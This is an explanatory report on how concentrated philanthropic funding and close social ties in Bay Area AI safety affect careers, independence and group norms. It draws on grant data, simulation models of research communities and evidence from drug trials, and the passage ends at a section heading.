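# Concentrated funding and close professional networks in Bay Area AI safety: effects on careers, independence and group norms

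## The donors, organisations and communities involved

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The part of the field focused on catastrophic risks, including human extinction, developed largely in the San Francisco Bay Area with funding from a few very rich donors. Many of its members also knew one another outside work, through blogs, shared houses, friendships and romances.

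People inside and outside AI safety disagree about how concentrated funding and close professional networks have affected the field. A small group with a patient funder can move fast, rely on trust and sustain an idea that no company or government would pay for. Its members can also hire their friends and all make the same mistakes. Much of the disagreement is about who funded whom and who knew whom, so this report first describes the donors, organisations and communities involved.

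### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers

The Rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, especially LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members want to reason better about both their own lives and the world. The closest thing they have to a common text is the Sequences, a long series of posts by Yudkowsky. He had earlier founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, so he is a founder of both the community and the research field.

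Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its institutions began in Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its members give to global health and farm animal welfare as well as to AI safety.

AI safety researchers are an occupational group, and people can enter it without joining a movement. Some came to the field through LessWrong or EA. Others are academics, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook and, with colleagues, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Still others are engineers on the safety teams of AI companies.

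The overlap between these communities is large but far from complete. Of about 540 LessWrong readers who answered the question in 2023, 28% considered themselves effective altruists, 35% said "sorta" and the other 37% did not. Only about 16% worked or studied in any area of AI, and nearly three-quarters said they did not see other members in person as part of their everyday life.

Effective altruists are even more geographically scattered. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 5.7% of respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, slightly fewer than in London (6.7%), and that most lived outside the major hubs. People choose whether to answer the survey, and a keen local organiser can raise a city's count, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the broad pattern is reliable enough, and it makes a story about a Berkeley group house weak evidence about effective altruists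 in general.

The Berkeley core is a dense network: most members have direct ties to each other, and colleagues often have other relationships as well. The writer Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, investigated its most troubled offshoots in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* and disclosed that the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Brennan still found the community as a whole "remarkably functional", with mutual support and barbecues far more common than cults.

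### Whose money

The largest philanthropic fortune behind the field belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises them on grants. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

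The FTX Future Fund, which was financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, had operated for less than a year when the FTX exchange went bankrupt. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is now closing, pooled gifts from many donors, including Open Philanthropy, and specialised in small grants, often to individuals.

The newest fortunes belong to the founders and staff of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager reported that other funders were working out how to spend "billions of dollars in philanthropic capital from AI company employees". EA Funds, the part of CEA that housed the LTFF, launched the Transformative AI Fund as its successor, explicitly betting that much of this money will arrive soon.

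Coefficient Giving (2025) offers an economic explanation for why AI safety depended on so few donors. A company that advances AI is rewarded immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on others, so competition leaves safety underfunded. Philanthropy can fill the gap, but most donors give to causes they already know, so an obscure cause depends on the rare rich person who finds the argument for it persuasive. Coefficient Giving has an interest in an explanation that makes its own work look useful, but the explanation fits the early years. The LTFF's manager recalls that when the fund started in 2017, few other funders were making grants in AI safety.

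### Donors, advisers and regrantors

Donors, advisers and regrantors are easy to confuse. A donor owns the money and makes the final decision on how it is spent. An adviser looks for projects, investigates them and recommends grants, which the donor may decline to fund. A regrantor gets a budget from a donor and uses their own judgement to spend it, without needing approval for each grant.

Coefficient Giving mainly advises donors, although people in the field routinely call it a funder. Its staff say they kept it separate from Good Ventures because they always meant to advise other donors too. Those donors gave over $100 million across all causes on its advice in 2024, and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025.

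The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a more unusual adviser, as it runs the application process and leaves the giving to the donor. It describes itself as a "virtual fund" in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names some of the twelve "Recommenders" who advised Tallinn that year; others chose to stay anonymous.

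The "S-Process" of the title is a shared calculation. Each evaluator ranks the candidate projects by priority, and each donor then decides which evaluators to trust and in what proportion. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. If one donor is giving $20 million and another $10 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. Donors never have to read an application, but their choice of which evaluators to trust strongly affects which projects get funded.

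SFF also has regrantors, whom it calls Speculators. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the grantmaking platform Manifund, about forty people hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Their influence extends beyond these budgets because a grant from one of them guarantees an applicant a place in SFF's next full round. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. Manifund also has regrantors, who make their decisions individually and in public.

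The same money can pass through several of these donors and organisations. Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own. Moskovitz gives on Coefficient's advice, but in 2026 he also joined Tallinn as a donor in SFF's main round. Moskovitz and Tallinn both put money into Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of the S-Process. Manifund's digest profiles thirteen funders, with a warning that some of the same dollars appear under more than one name, so many grantmakers can depend on a few donors.

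A single donor can fund several independent judgements by letting people who disagree choose the grants. Those people may not be fully independent of one another, however, because in this field the same people appear in several funding programmes. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF Recommenders in 2024 and evaluators for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Oliver Habryka helped to design SFF's process, managed grants at the LTFF, started Lightcone Commons and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong.

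The LTFF deliberately chose researchers and organisers who make grants part-time. Its managers thought they judge projects better than full-time officials, who lose touch with the work. A commenter on the closure notice objected that in so small a field, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. Both points seem right, since the grantmakers' familiarity with the field and its people gives them useful knowledge but also creates conflicts of interest.

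### Berkeley, mostly

Much of what outsiders call the San Francisco scene is across the bay in Berkeley. MIRI and Russell's centre are there, along with the Center for Applied Rationality, a MIRI spin-off that runs workshops on reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, have offices in San Francisco itself, and Coefficient Giving announced its new name from there. BlueDot moved its headquarters to the city in 2026 and plans a campus for more than 200 people.

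Two Berkeley sites, Constellation and Lighthaven, come up repeatedly. Constellation is a shared office that hosts and incubates research organisations and takes in individual researchers as residents and visiting fellows. Convening people is part of its stated mission, and its job advertisement *Recruiter* lists catered lunches and dinners and "regular interaction with AI safety researchers and thought leaders" among the benefits. Lightcone Infrastructure runs both the community's main website and Lighthaven, a conference centre that is one of the community's main meeting places.

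Brennan identifies Benton House as the first Rationalist group house and reports that its founders meant it to recruit talented young members. One resident, who had arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program there. Getting a home, job training and a cause from the same place helped that resident, but it would have made leaving harder for anyone the arrangement suited less well.

Many newcomers now arrive through MATS, a training programme in which an established researcher mentors them on their own project. Constellation lists MATS and a fellowship that Anthropic runs as partners.

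### Chronology

- 2000: Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later takes the name MIRI.
- 2009: LessWrong goes online.
- 2012: The Center for Applied Rationality starts in Berkeley, and the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford.
- 2015: The team that becomes Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety.
- 2017: The LTFF starts. In June Open Philanthropy separates from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had begun it in partnership with Good Ventures, as GiveWell (2017) records.
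- 2019: SFF starts, with Tallinn's money.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund opens in February and shuts in November.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- August 2026: EA Funds announces the end of the LTFF and opens the Transformative AI Fund.
- September 2026: SFF publishes the results of its first round with two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz.
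- December 2026: Lightcone Commons plans to close its second round in the middle of the month.

### Careers, independence and norms

Concentrated money and close ties could have changed many things. Three are at issue here.

The simplest effects are on careers, meaning who gets trained, hired and funded, and who gives up or never gets in. The way funders choose projects already has some bearing on this. In Manifund's digest, the five funders that expected to give the most in 2026 took no general applications. Coefficient Giving, the largest, did run open calls on set themes, and one of its teams accepted other proposals. But these funders mostly find their own projects, so it's hard for people they have never heard of to get noticed. Small grants are much more accessible. BlueDot gives up to $20,000 based on a form that takes about fifteen minutes, and answers in five days on average.

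Independence is the freedom of a person or organisation to reach and publish a conclusion that a funder, employer or close colleague would dislike. It is tested by what happens when someone publishes such a conclusion, so an organisation that has never disagreed with its funder may or may not be independent.

Norms are what the group treats as admirable, ordinary or unacceptable. They cover whether people live with their colleagues, how the group responds to critics and complaints, and deference, the habit of adopting a view because respected members hold it. Brennan observes that many effective altruists defer to more experienced ones, and that effective altruists themselves have widely criticised this habit.

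Money can bend judgement by three routes, and the difference between them matters for everything that follows.

Direct pressure means that a funder or employer asks for, rewards or punishes a particular conclusion. For example, a newspaper owner might call the editor to kill a story about an advertiser. The closest recent case in this field is hard to classify. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF punished speech, but the notice, as Manifund quotes it, doesn't identify the statements, so it's unclear whether they included a research conclusion.

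Selection means that funders back people who already agree with them, which shifts the average view in the field even though nobody is pressured or changes their mind. Tallinn publishes his priorities, which include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Someone who sincerely favours such measures has a better chance of his support than someone who sincerely thinks them useless. Neither has been dishonest, and both can see from the list what he favours.

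Anticipation means that people avoid saying or studying what they expect a funder or employer to dislike, without anyone asking them to. The departing LTFF manager described something close to this as a grantmaker: "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". The mechanism is the same, although the worry was legal and reputational risk to the host organisation rather than a donor's opinions, and the manager thought CEA's caution reasonable.

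Direct pressure tends to produce a document or a witness. Selection shows up only as a pattern across many grants, and a donor who backed whoever was right would produce the same pattern. Anticipation leaves almost no evidence, because its effect is that a paper never gets written. The absence of evidence for direct pressure therefore reveals little about selection or anticipation.

The effects of concentrated funding are hard to isolate because nobody can observe how the field would have developed under other funders, and no amount of data changes that. Suppose nine in ten of a funder's grantees share its view of how dangerous AI is. The grantees may have adjusted their views to suit the funder, the funder may have chosen them because they already agreed, or both may have been persuaded by the same arguments.

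Whether the field's narrow range of views counts as a harm also depends on what would have happened without one dominant donor, which is unknown. A critic and a defender can therefore agree on every grant in the record and still disagree about the harm. Coefficient Giving claims to have "jumpstarted" the field, seven years before ChatGPT. If that is correct, there might have been hardly any field without it, and the narrowness would be a modest drawback by comparison. If other donors would have come forward, perhaps a little later, the narrowness looks like a real loss.

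The nearest substitutes for the missing comparison are times when a large funder suddenly left and places where the field developed among different people. Both are imperfect comparisons because the FTX Future Fund disappeared during a scandal that damaged much else, and Open Philanthropy made grants in London as well as Berkeley.

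## What formal models predict for a field with few funders and close ties

Philosophers of science can make the missing comparison with computer simulations of research communities. They run a simulation many times, then change who gets money or who talks to whom and run it again. Whole communities can end up with false beliefs even though the simulated researchers report all their results, revise their beliefs sensibly and never slant a conclusion to please anyone.

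A simulation of this kind can show that a mechanism works under the simulation's rules, but not whether it operates in Berkeley. Some of the best-known results also depend heavily on which rules are chosen.

### Funding people who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with a disagreement among cardiologists around 1980 about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought the drugs might be dangerous and judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less. Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth published prolifically and chaired the conference on how regulators should assess such drugs. In 1989 a large trial showed that the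 drugs sharply raised the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid for any of this work. They chose him for his views, and their money made those views influential. Winkle's case is less clear-cut, because the companies cancelled his contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects, which comes close to direct pressure.

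In Holman and Bruner's model, twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and leaving the patient alone, which succeeds 50% of the time. The researchers don't know these rates. In each round, they each use the treatment they currently think is better, count the successes, and see the counts of the colleagues they have ties to. They then revise their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a probability.

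Researchers in the model differ in productivity, and each starts with between 50 and 100 trials a round. They also differ in method, because honest doctors can count different things as success. Someone who looks for a steadier heartbeat will record more successes for the drug than someone who counts survivors. Each researcher therefore has a personal success rate for each treatment, scattered around the true one. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher quits and a newcomer replaces them. The newcomer learns a method from an existing researcher, and those who run more trials are more likely to be the teacher.

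Holman and Bruner then add a company to the model. It pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods overstate the drug's benefit by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. It never asks anyone to change a method or hide a result. But the extra trials give colleagues more data that favors the drug, and they make the funded researchers more likely to train the next generation. Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding lowered the chance further.

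The company could do this only when researchers used different methods. If they all used the same one, it had nobody to favour and its money did no harm. Diversity therefore gives a selective funder a choice of whom to support, which complicates the common view that it protects a field against bias.

A second funder doesn't necessarily help. In Holman and Bruner's model, adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the community do worse, because the company's money had helped make those researchers productive. The agency helped only when it ignored trials the company had paid for. An AI safety donor who judges applicants by their track record could make the same mistake if an earlier donor's grants paid for the work behind that record.

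One objection to this model is that no funder can know in advance how often a scientist's method will give a welcome result. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) raises this objection and instead models a funder that learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to renew scientists who produced welcome results. Over 400 rounds, this funder still pulled a community of 100 scientists away from the truth, and when methods varied enough, it could move the consensus to the opposite conclusion. The funder had to keep experimenting, with half its choices made at random, because one that committed early to a few apparent favourites failed. Adding a second funder that gave out money at random made the false consensus much harder to produce.

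Selection by a single funder can change a field quickly. Suppose 1,000 researchers study a question that matters to their only funder. Half use methods that give the funder's preferred result 60% of the time, and half use methods that give it 40% of the time. After each round, the funder renews only those who got the preferred result, and everyone else leaves the field. After n rounds, the first group's share of the remaining researchers is 0.6ⁿ / (0.6ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ).

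| Rounds | Researchers left with 60% methods | Researchers left with 40% methods | Share with 60% methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 3 | 108 | 32 | 77% |
| 4 | 65 | 13 | 84% |
| 5 | 39 | 5 | 88% |

Nobody in this invented field changed their mind, and the funder doesn't need to know that there are two kinds of method. If the survivors train enough newcomers to fill the empty places, the field returns to its old size but keeps the new proportions of the two methods.

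The renewal rule is probably harsher than a real funder's, and softening it greatly weakens the effect. If the funder also renews half of the researchers with unwelcome results, the favoured methods reach only 66% after five rounds. Adding a second funder with the same preference changes nothing, but if a second funder with the opposite preference handles half the renewals, the split stays at 50%. Selection therefore depends more on how much funders agree than on how many there are.

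Selection also changes a field's methods far more than its findings, so methods can become very uniform while published results still look mixed. After five rounds of selection, the favoured methods make up 88% of the field, but the share of studies with the preferred result has risen only from 50% to 58%, and it can never pass 60%.

This arithmetic is the same whether the funder is right or wrong. Holman and Bruner assume that the drug is worse than no treatment, so the harm from selection in their model follows from that assumption. If the early AI safety donors were right that advanced AI is dangerous, backing people who agreed with them would have moved the field towards the truth faster than even-handed funding. Much of the disagreement about these donors is over whether they were right about the danger, which the models can't settle.

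### When everyone hears everything

Selection doesn't require close ties, since Holman and Bruner got similar results for dense and sparse networks. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) studied the effects of close ties without a funder.

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse, and each uses the one they think is better. Only those who favour the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if everyone gives up on it, no one produces more evidence about it.

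Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think it is probably better try it. They are right, but each gets a discouraging result, which has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The chance of both getting such a result when the treatment is better is 16%. When all four pool the results and apply Bayes's rule, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone is now below 50%, so nobody tries the new treatment again or finds out that they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would still have been 56% and they would have run another trial.

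A fully connected group settles quickly because everyone gets all the data at once, but it also errs more often because an unlucky batch of results reaches everyone while opinions are still weak. If the researchers form a ring, and each hears only from the two people beside them, the same batch discourages at most three people. Someone on the far side of the ring keeps testing, and good results can spread back from there.

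Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several network shapes. Rings were the most reliable but the slowest, and fully connected groups were the reverse. He then tested every possible network of three to six people and found that density, the share of possible ties that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure. A very well-connected person at the centre did no harm apart from the ties they added.

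In this model, a dense group may drop a good idea too early, but there is no reason to expect it to cling to an idea that its own tests keep contradicting. If the new treatment is actually worse, the people who use it keep collecting evidence against it and eventually stop.

Research on stomach ulcers seems to have gone wrong in roughly this way. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. The theory was right, but it took about thirty years to regain support.

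In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that strong initial opinions, like isolation, make researchers less likely to rush into agreement. Researchers with strong opinions go on testing a favourite idea after a few bad results. But Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree on anything.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, and this effect disappeared in most of them. Zollman had made the problem extremely hard by giving the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%. For ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, raising the better rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% eliminated the advantage. The advantage also shrank when there were more researchers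 or when they collected more data between updates. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always got the right answer and the fully connected group got it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

That would be a very bad tradeoff for a field that thinks it has little time. Even where the effect is real, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather keep people talking and make other changes, such as asking for more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. They also cite an earlier model by Holman and Bruner in which some members push a fixed view regardless of the evidence. Better-connected communities did better in that model, so close ties can protect a group from partisans as well as expose it to results that mislead by chance.

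AI safety in its early years plausibly fell within the range where a dense network hurts. Few people worked on it, they had little data, and it was hard to tell whether one approach was better than another. Researchers who run experiments on existing AI models get results much faster, so the effect should be weak among them. Questions such as how likely a catastrophe is remain hard, but nobody can test them by repeated trials, so the model fits them badly.

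The model also leaves out deference. Its simulated researchers exchange data and count each result once. Friends and housemates also exchange opinions, and someone who defers to three colleagues may be counting the same evidence three times. This would probably make premature agreement more common, and a larger group would not necessarily avoid it.

### Picking the projects that look best

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017), Avin, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, simulates a funder that has no preferred answer and wants only the most important discoveries. The model treats research as a landscape where each point is a possible project, neighbouring points are similar projects, and height is the importance of what the project would find. The funder gives grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, the researcher proposes the best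 project next to the last one and competes with newcomers who start at random points. About one applicant in five succeeds. Each simulation covers fifty years.

In Avin's model, a funder who could see the whole map would choose the highest points. Real reviewers can judge only proposals that resemble work they know, so Avin lets them see only two steps from any project that someone has already taken on. He bases this limit on an experiment in which review scores dropped steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new. A funder who chooses the best-looking projects within that range funds work on hills that researchers have already found and never learns about a higher one across the map.

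Success makes this worse. Once a project is finished, there is no value left to gain from it, and in Avin's fuller version of the model, a major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new group of valuable ones elsewhere. A funder who stays close to past successes therefore increasingly funds projects that have lost much of their value.

A lottery wastes money on dull projects, but it sends people to unexplored places. On large maps (at least 100 by 100 projects), a lottery did much better than choosing the best-looking proposals. On smaller maps the choice of rule mattered less. Avin also tried a mixed rule that gave half the money to the best-looking proposals and distributed the other half by lottery among proposals beyond the reviewers' view. On large maps, with all the effects of discovery included, the mixed rule did about as well as a funder who could see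 everything.

The results depend on how far reviewers can see. The pure lottery did better when they could see two or three steps, and the mixed rule still had an advantage at four or five. If the LTFF's part-time grantmakers judged unfamiliar projects better than officials would, central selection did less harm there than Avin's main results imply. But grantmakers who all come from one community may be very good at judging one kind of unfamiliar project and barely able to judge others.

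Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, argues that Avin's model is too favorable to lotteries. In that model, researchers who lose their funding leave at once and their replacements can start anywhere on the map, so a lottery brings in new ideas at an unrealistic rate. Real newcomers usually train in existing groups and start close to their teachers' work. Sakamoto built a model with slower turnover and added baseline funding, a small steady grant for every researcher. In many situations, peer review combined with baseline funding beat peer review combined with a lottery. The best balance between competitive and guaranteed money depended largely on how easily people from other disciplines could enter the field.

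For AI safety, this probably weakens the case for a lottery. Newcomers who come through MATS also start on topics close to their mentors' work, so a random draw from applicants might not reach many new topics. Modest long-term salaries might do more. Avin's simulated researchers are also all equally able, and choosing at random has a bigger downside where ability varies a lot and funders can recognise it. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reports that the Health Research Council of New Zealand and the Volkswagen Foundation both use lotteries to choose some of their grants for novel ideas.

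### A check against drug trials

Some of these predictions can be tested with data from medicine, which has many studies with company funding and many without it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compare the two kinds of study for drugs and medical devices. It reports risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in sponsored studies by how often it happens in the others, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

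| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

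If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence for that ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low. The range for harms is so wide that readers can conclude almost nothing from it.

Sponsored studies did better than other studies on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, and about as well on most other standard checks. Cochrane's reviewers therefore attribute the difference to biases that these checks miss. Selection would produce this pattern, because favoring some methods for funding can bias the results even if every study passes inspection. Choices within a study could also produce it. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists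 the routes that the reviewers identified, including how a sponsor frames the question, analyses the data and decides which results to report.

The size of the effect is also roughly what selection could produce. In the worked example, selection can make the preferred result at most 1.2 times as common as at the start (60% against 50%). A slightly larger difference between methods would raise that ratio to 1.27. But the gap between results and conclusions is harder to explain by selection alone, because it appears within individual papers, whose conclusions are more favourable than their data support. The risk ratios can't show how much each mechanism contributes, or rule out a more innocent one in which companies pay mainly for trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

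AI safety shares the features of medicine that make selection possible. Its researchers disagree about methods, its evidence is often weak, and funders can learn an applicant's views before making a grant. In some ways it is more vulnerable to selection than medicine. Drug trials can record whether patients survive, while forecasts about future AI may go unchecked for years. Medicine has also long had large public funders, but early AI safety researchers who lost a major donor had few other sources of funding.

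Most AI safety donors have different motives from drug companies. A drug company makes money when a trial favours its drug. Most AI safety donors sell no product that depends on a particular finding, though donations derived from Anthropic shares are an exception. Someone who gives away a fortune to prevent a catastrophe also has a good reason to want to know if the catastrophe is unlikely, because the money could then do more good elsewhere. Such a donor can still be attached to an old belief, or choose people who share it because they seem more sensible. That is enough to start selection, but the effect is probably smaller than it is for drug companies, so the figure of 1.27 can't be applied directly to AI safety.

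### What to look for in the field's records

If selection shaped AI safety, what researchers wrote before their first grant should predict who got funded, and their conclusions should change little afterwards. The field's average view would still shift, because dissenters left and favoured researchers trained most of the newcomers. That shift should last for some time after a funder withdraws, because the students keep their teachers' methods. Pressure or anticipation is a better explanation if researchers' conclusions change soon after the money arrives, or if their summaries suit the funder better than their data do.

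If a network is too dense, most of the field would drop some lines of research at about the same time, after a few disappointing results, and people with few ties to the centre would later make them work. Such cases should be most common where ties are densest and rare where experiments are cheap and plentiful. Co-authorship records can help measure how dense the ties are.

Avin's model predicts that new grants will resemble old ones and that the same people will keep getting their grants renewed. In his simulations, renewal rates were high when the funder chose the best-looking projects and low under a lottery. High renewal rates alone prove little, since good researchers deserve renewal. Stronger evidence would be a finding that projects the main funders rejected or never saw turned out to be important about as often as the ones they funded.

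## Grant records: how much of the money came from how few donors

A selective funder distorts a field more when it controls more of the money. Grant records can show how much one funder controls, but they show little about whether the funders agree.

In 2025 about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety came through Coefficient Giving. That share comes from adding up the amounts in Manifund's digest of funders.

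| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | 2026 estimate ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| SFF | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
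| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if one funder provides all the money and 0.1 if ten funders provide equal amounts. For 2025 it is about 0.54 (0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² and so on), and Coefficient's share accounts for 0.52 of the 0.54. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

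Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. For 2025 that number is 1.85, even though Manifund's grant database, Trace, lists more than 800 funders.

The 2025 amounts are rough, but the plausible corrections are fairly small. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its grants through Manifund, so that money is counted twice. Removing the duplicate changes Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point. Excluding the $85 million of Coefficient's $409 million that came from its fund for catastrophic risks in general has a bigger effect, giving a share of 67% and an index of 0.48. Astralis has no 2025 figure, but it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Counting $30 million for it in 2025 would lower Coefficient's share to 69%, with the $85 million included.

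Other errors have the opposite effect. Coefficient committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, more than the $324 million its public database lists for its whole AI fund. The share is between 63% and 74%, depending on which corrections one accepts.

### The 2026 estimates

On Manifund's estimates for 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 54% and the index falls to 0.33, the value three equal funders would produce. Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because giving by all other funders rises from $157 million to $852 million.

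Much of that $852 million is a forecast. The largest item is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1. Without it, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index 0.42. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its interests, including animal welfare.

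Coefficient's $1 billion figure is better supported. Manifund's profile describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but the underlying announcement is narrower. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion in AI grantmaking from Good Ventures alone, and more from other donors Coefficient advises. By September, Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding were on track to pass $1 billion, not counting biosecurity, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

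Coefficient Giving itself had not been sure of this in March, when its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

In the autumn, the public database was missing most of the increase. It listed about $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts, while Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone. The missing grants included Coefficient's largest for AI safety so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Annual shares also fluctuate with the timing of large grants. For example, the research group Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, but a total based on commitments counts all of it in the first year.

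### Counting by donor

These shares count each grantmaker as a separate source of money. Coefficient Giving says it worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away came from the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna.

Other donors gave at least $200 million on Coefficient's advice in 2025. Coefficient doesn't say how much of that went to AI safety, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reports that Coefficient's outside donors had given mostly to global health. Even on the generous assumption that half of the $200 million went to AI safety and that the $409 million includes all of it, Good Ventures would still have supplied 55% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025.

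For 2026, a count by donor also has to include the money Moskovitz is giving outside Good Ventures. He is providing $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in its main round, and a tentative list for the first round of Lightcone Commons showed him giving about $5 million. Adding both to Good Ventures' $1 billion raises his and Tuna's share of the 2026 total from 54% to about 56%.

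That hardly changes the picture of the field, but it matters to individual grantees. The man who funds Coefficient also provided 46% of SFF's main round, so an organisation with a grant from each has two backers that are less independent of each other than they appear.

Whether to count donors or grantmakers depends on the worry. If the worry is losing funding, the number of donors matters, because both sets of grants would shrink if Moskovitz lost his fortune or his interest in AI, no matter who had chosen them. But if the worry is that one small group decides what gets funded, SFF's evaluators provide a partial check on Coefficient's staff, even when the evaluators are recommending uses for Moskovitz's money. A new donor who follows Coefficient's advice adds a second fortune but leaves the same people choosing the grants. Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety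 in 2025.

### Why published shares disagree

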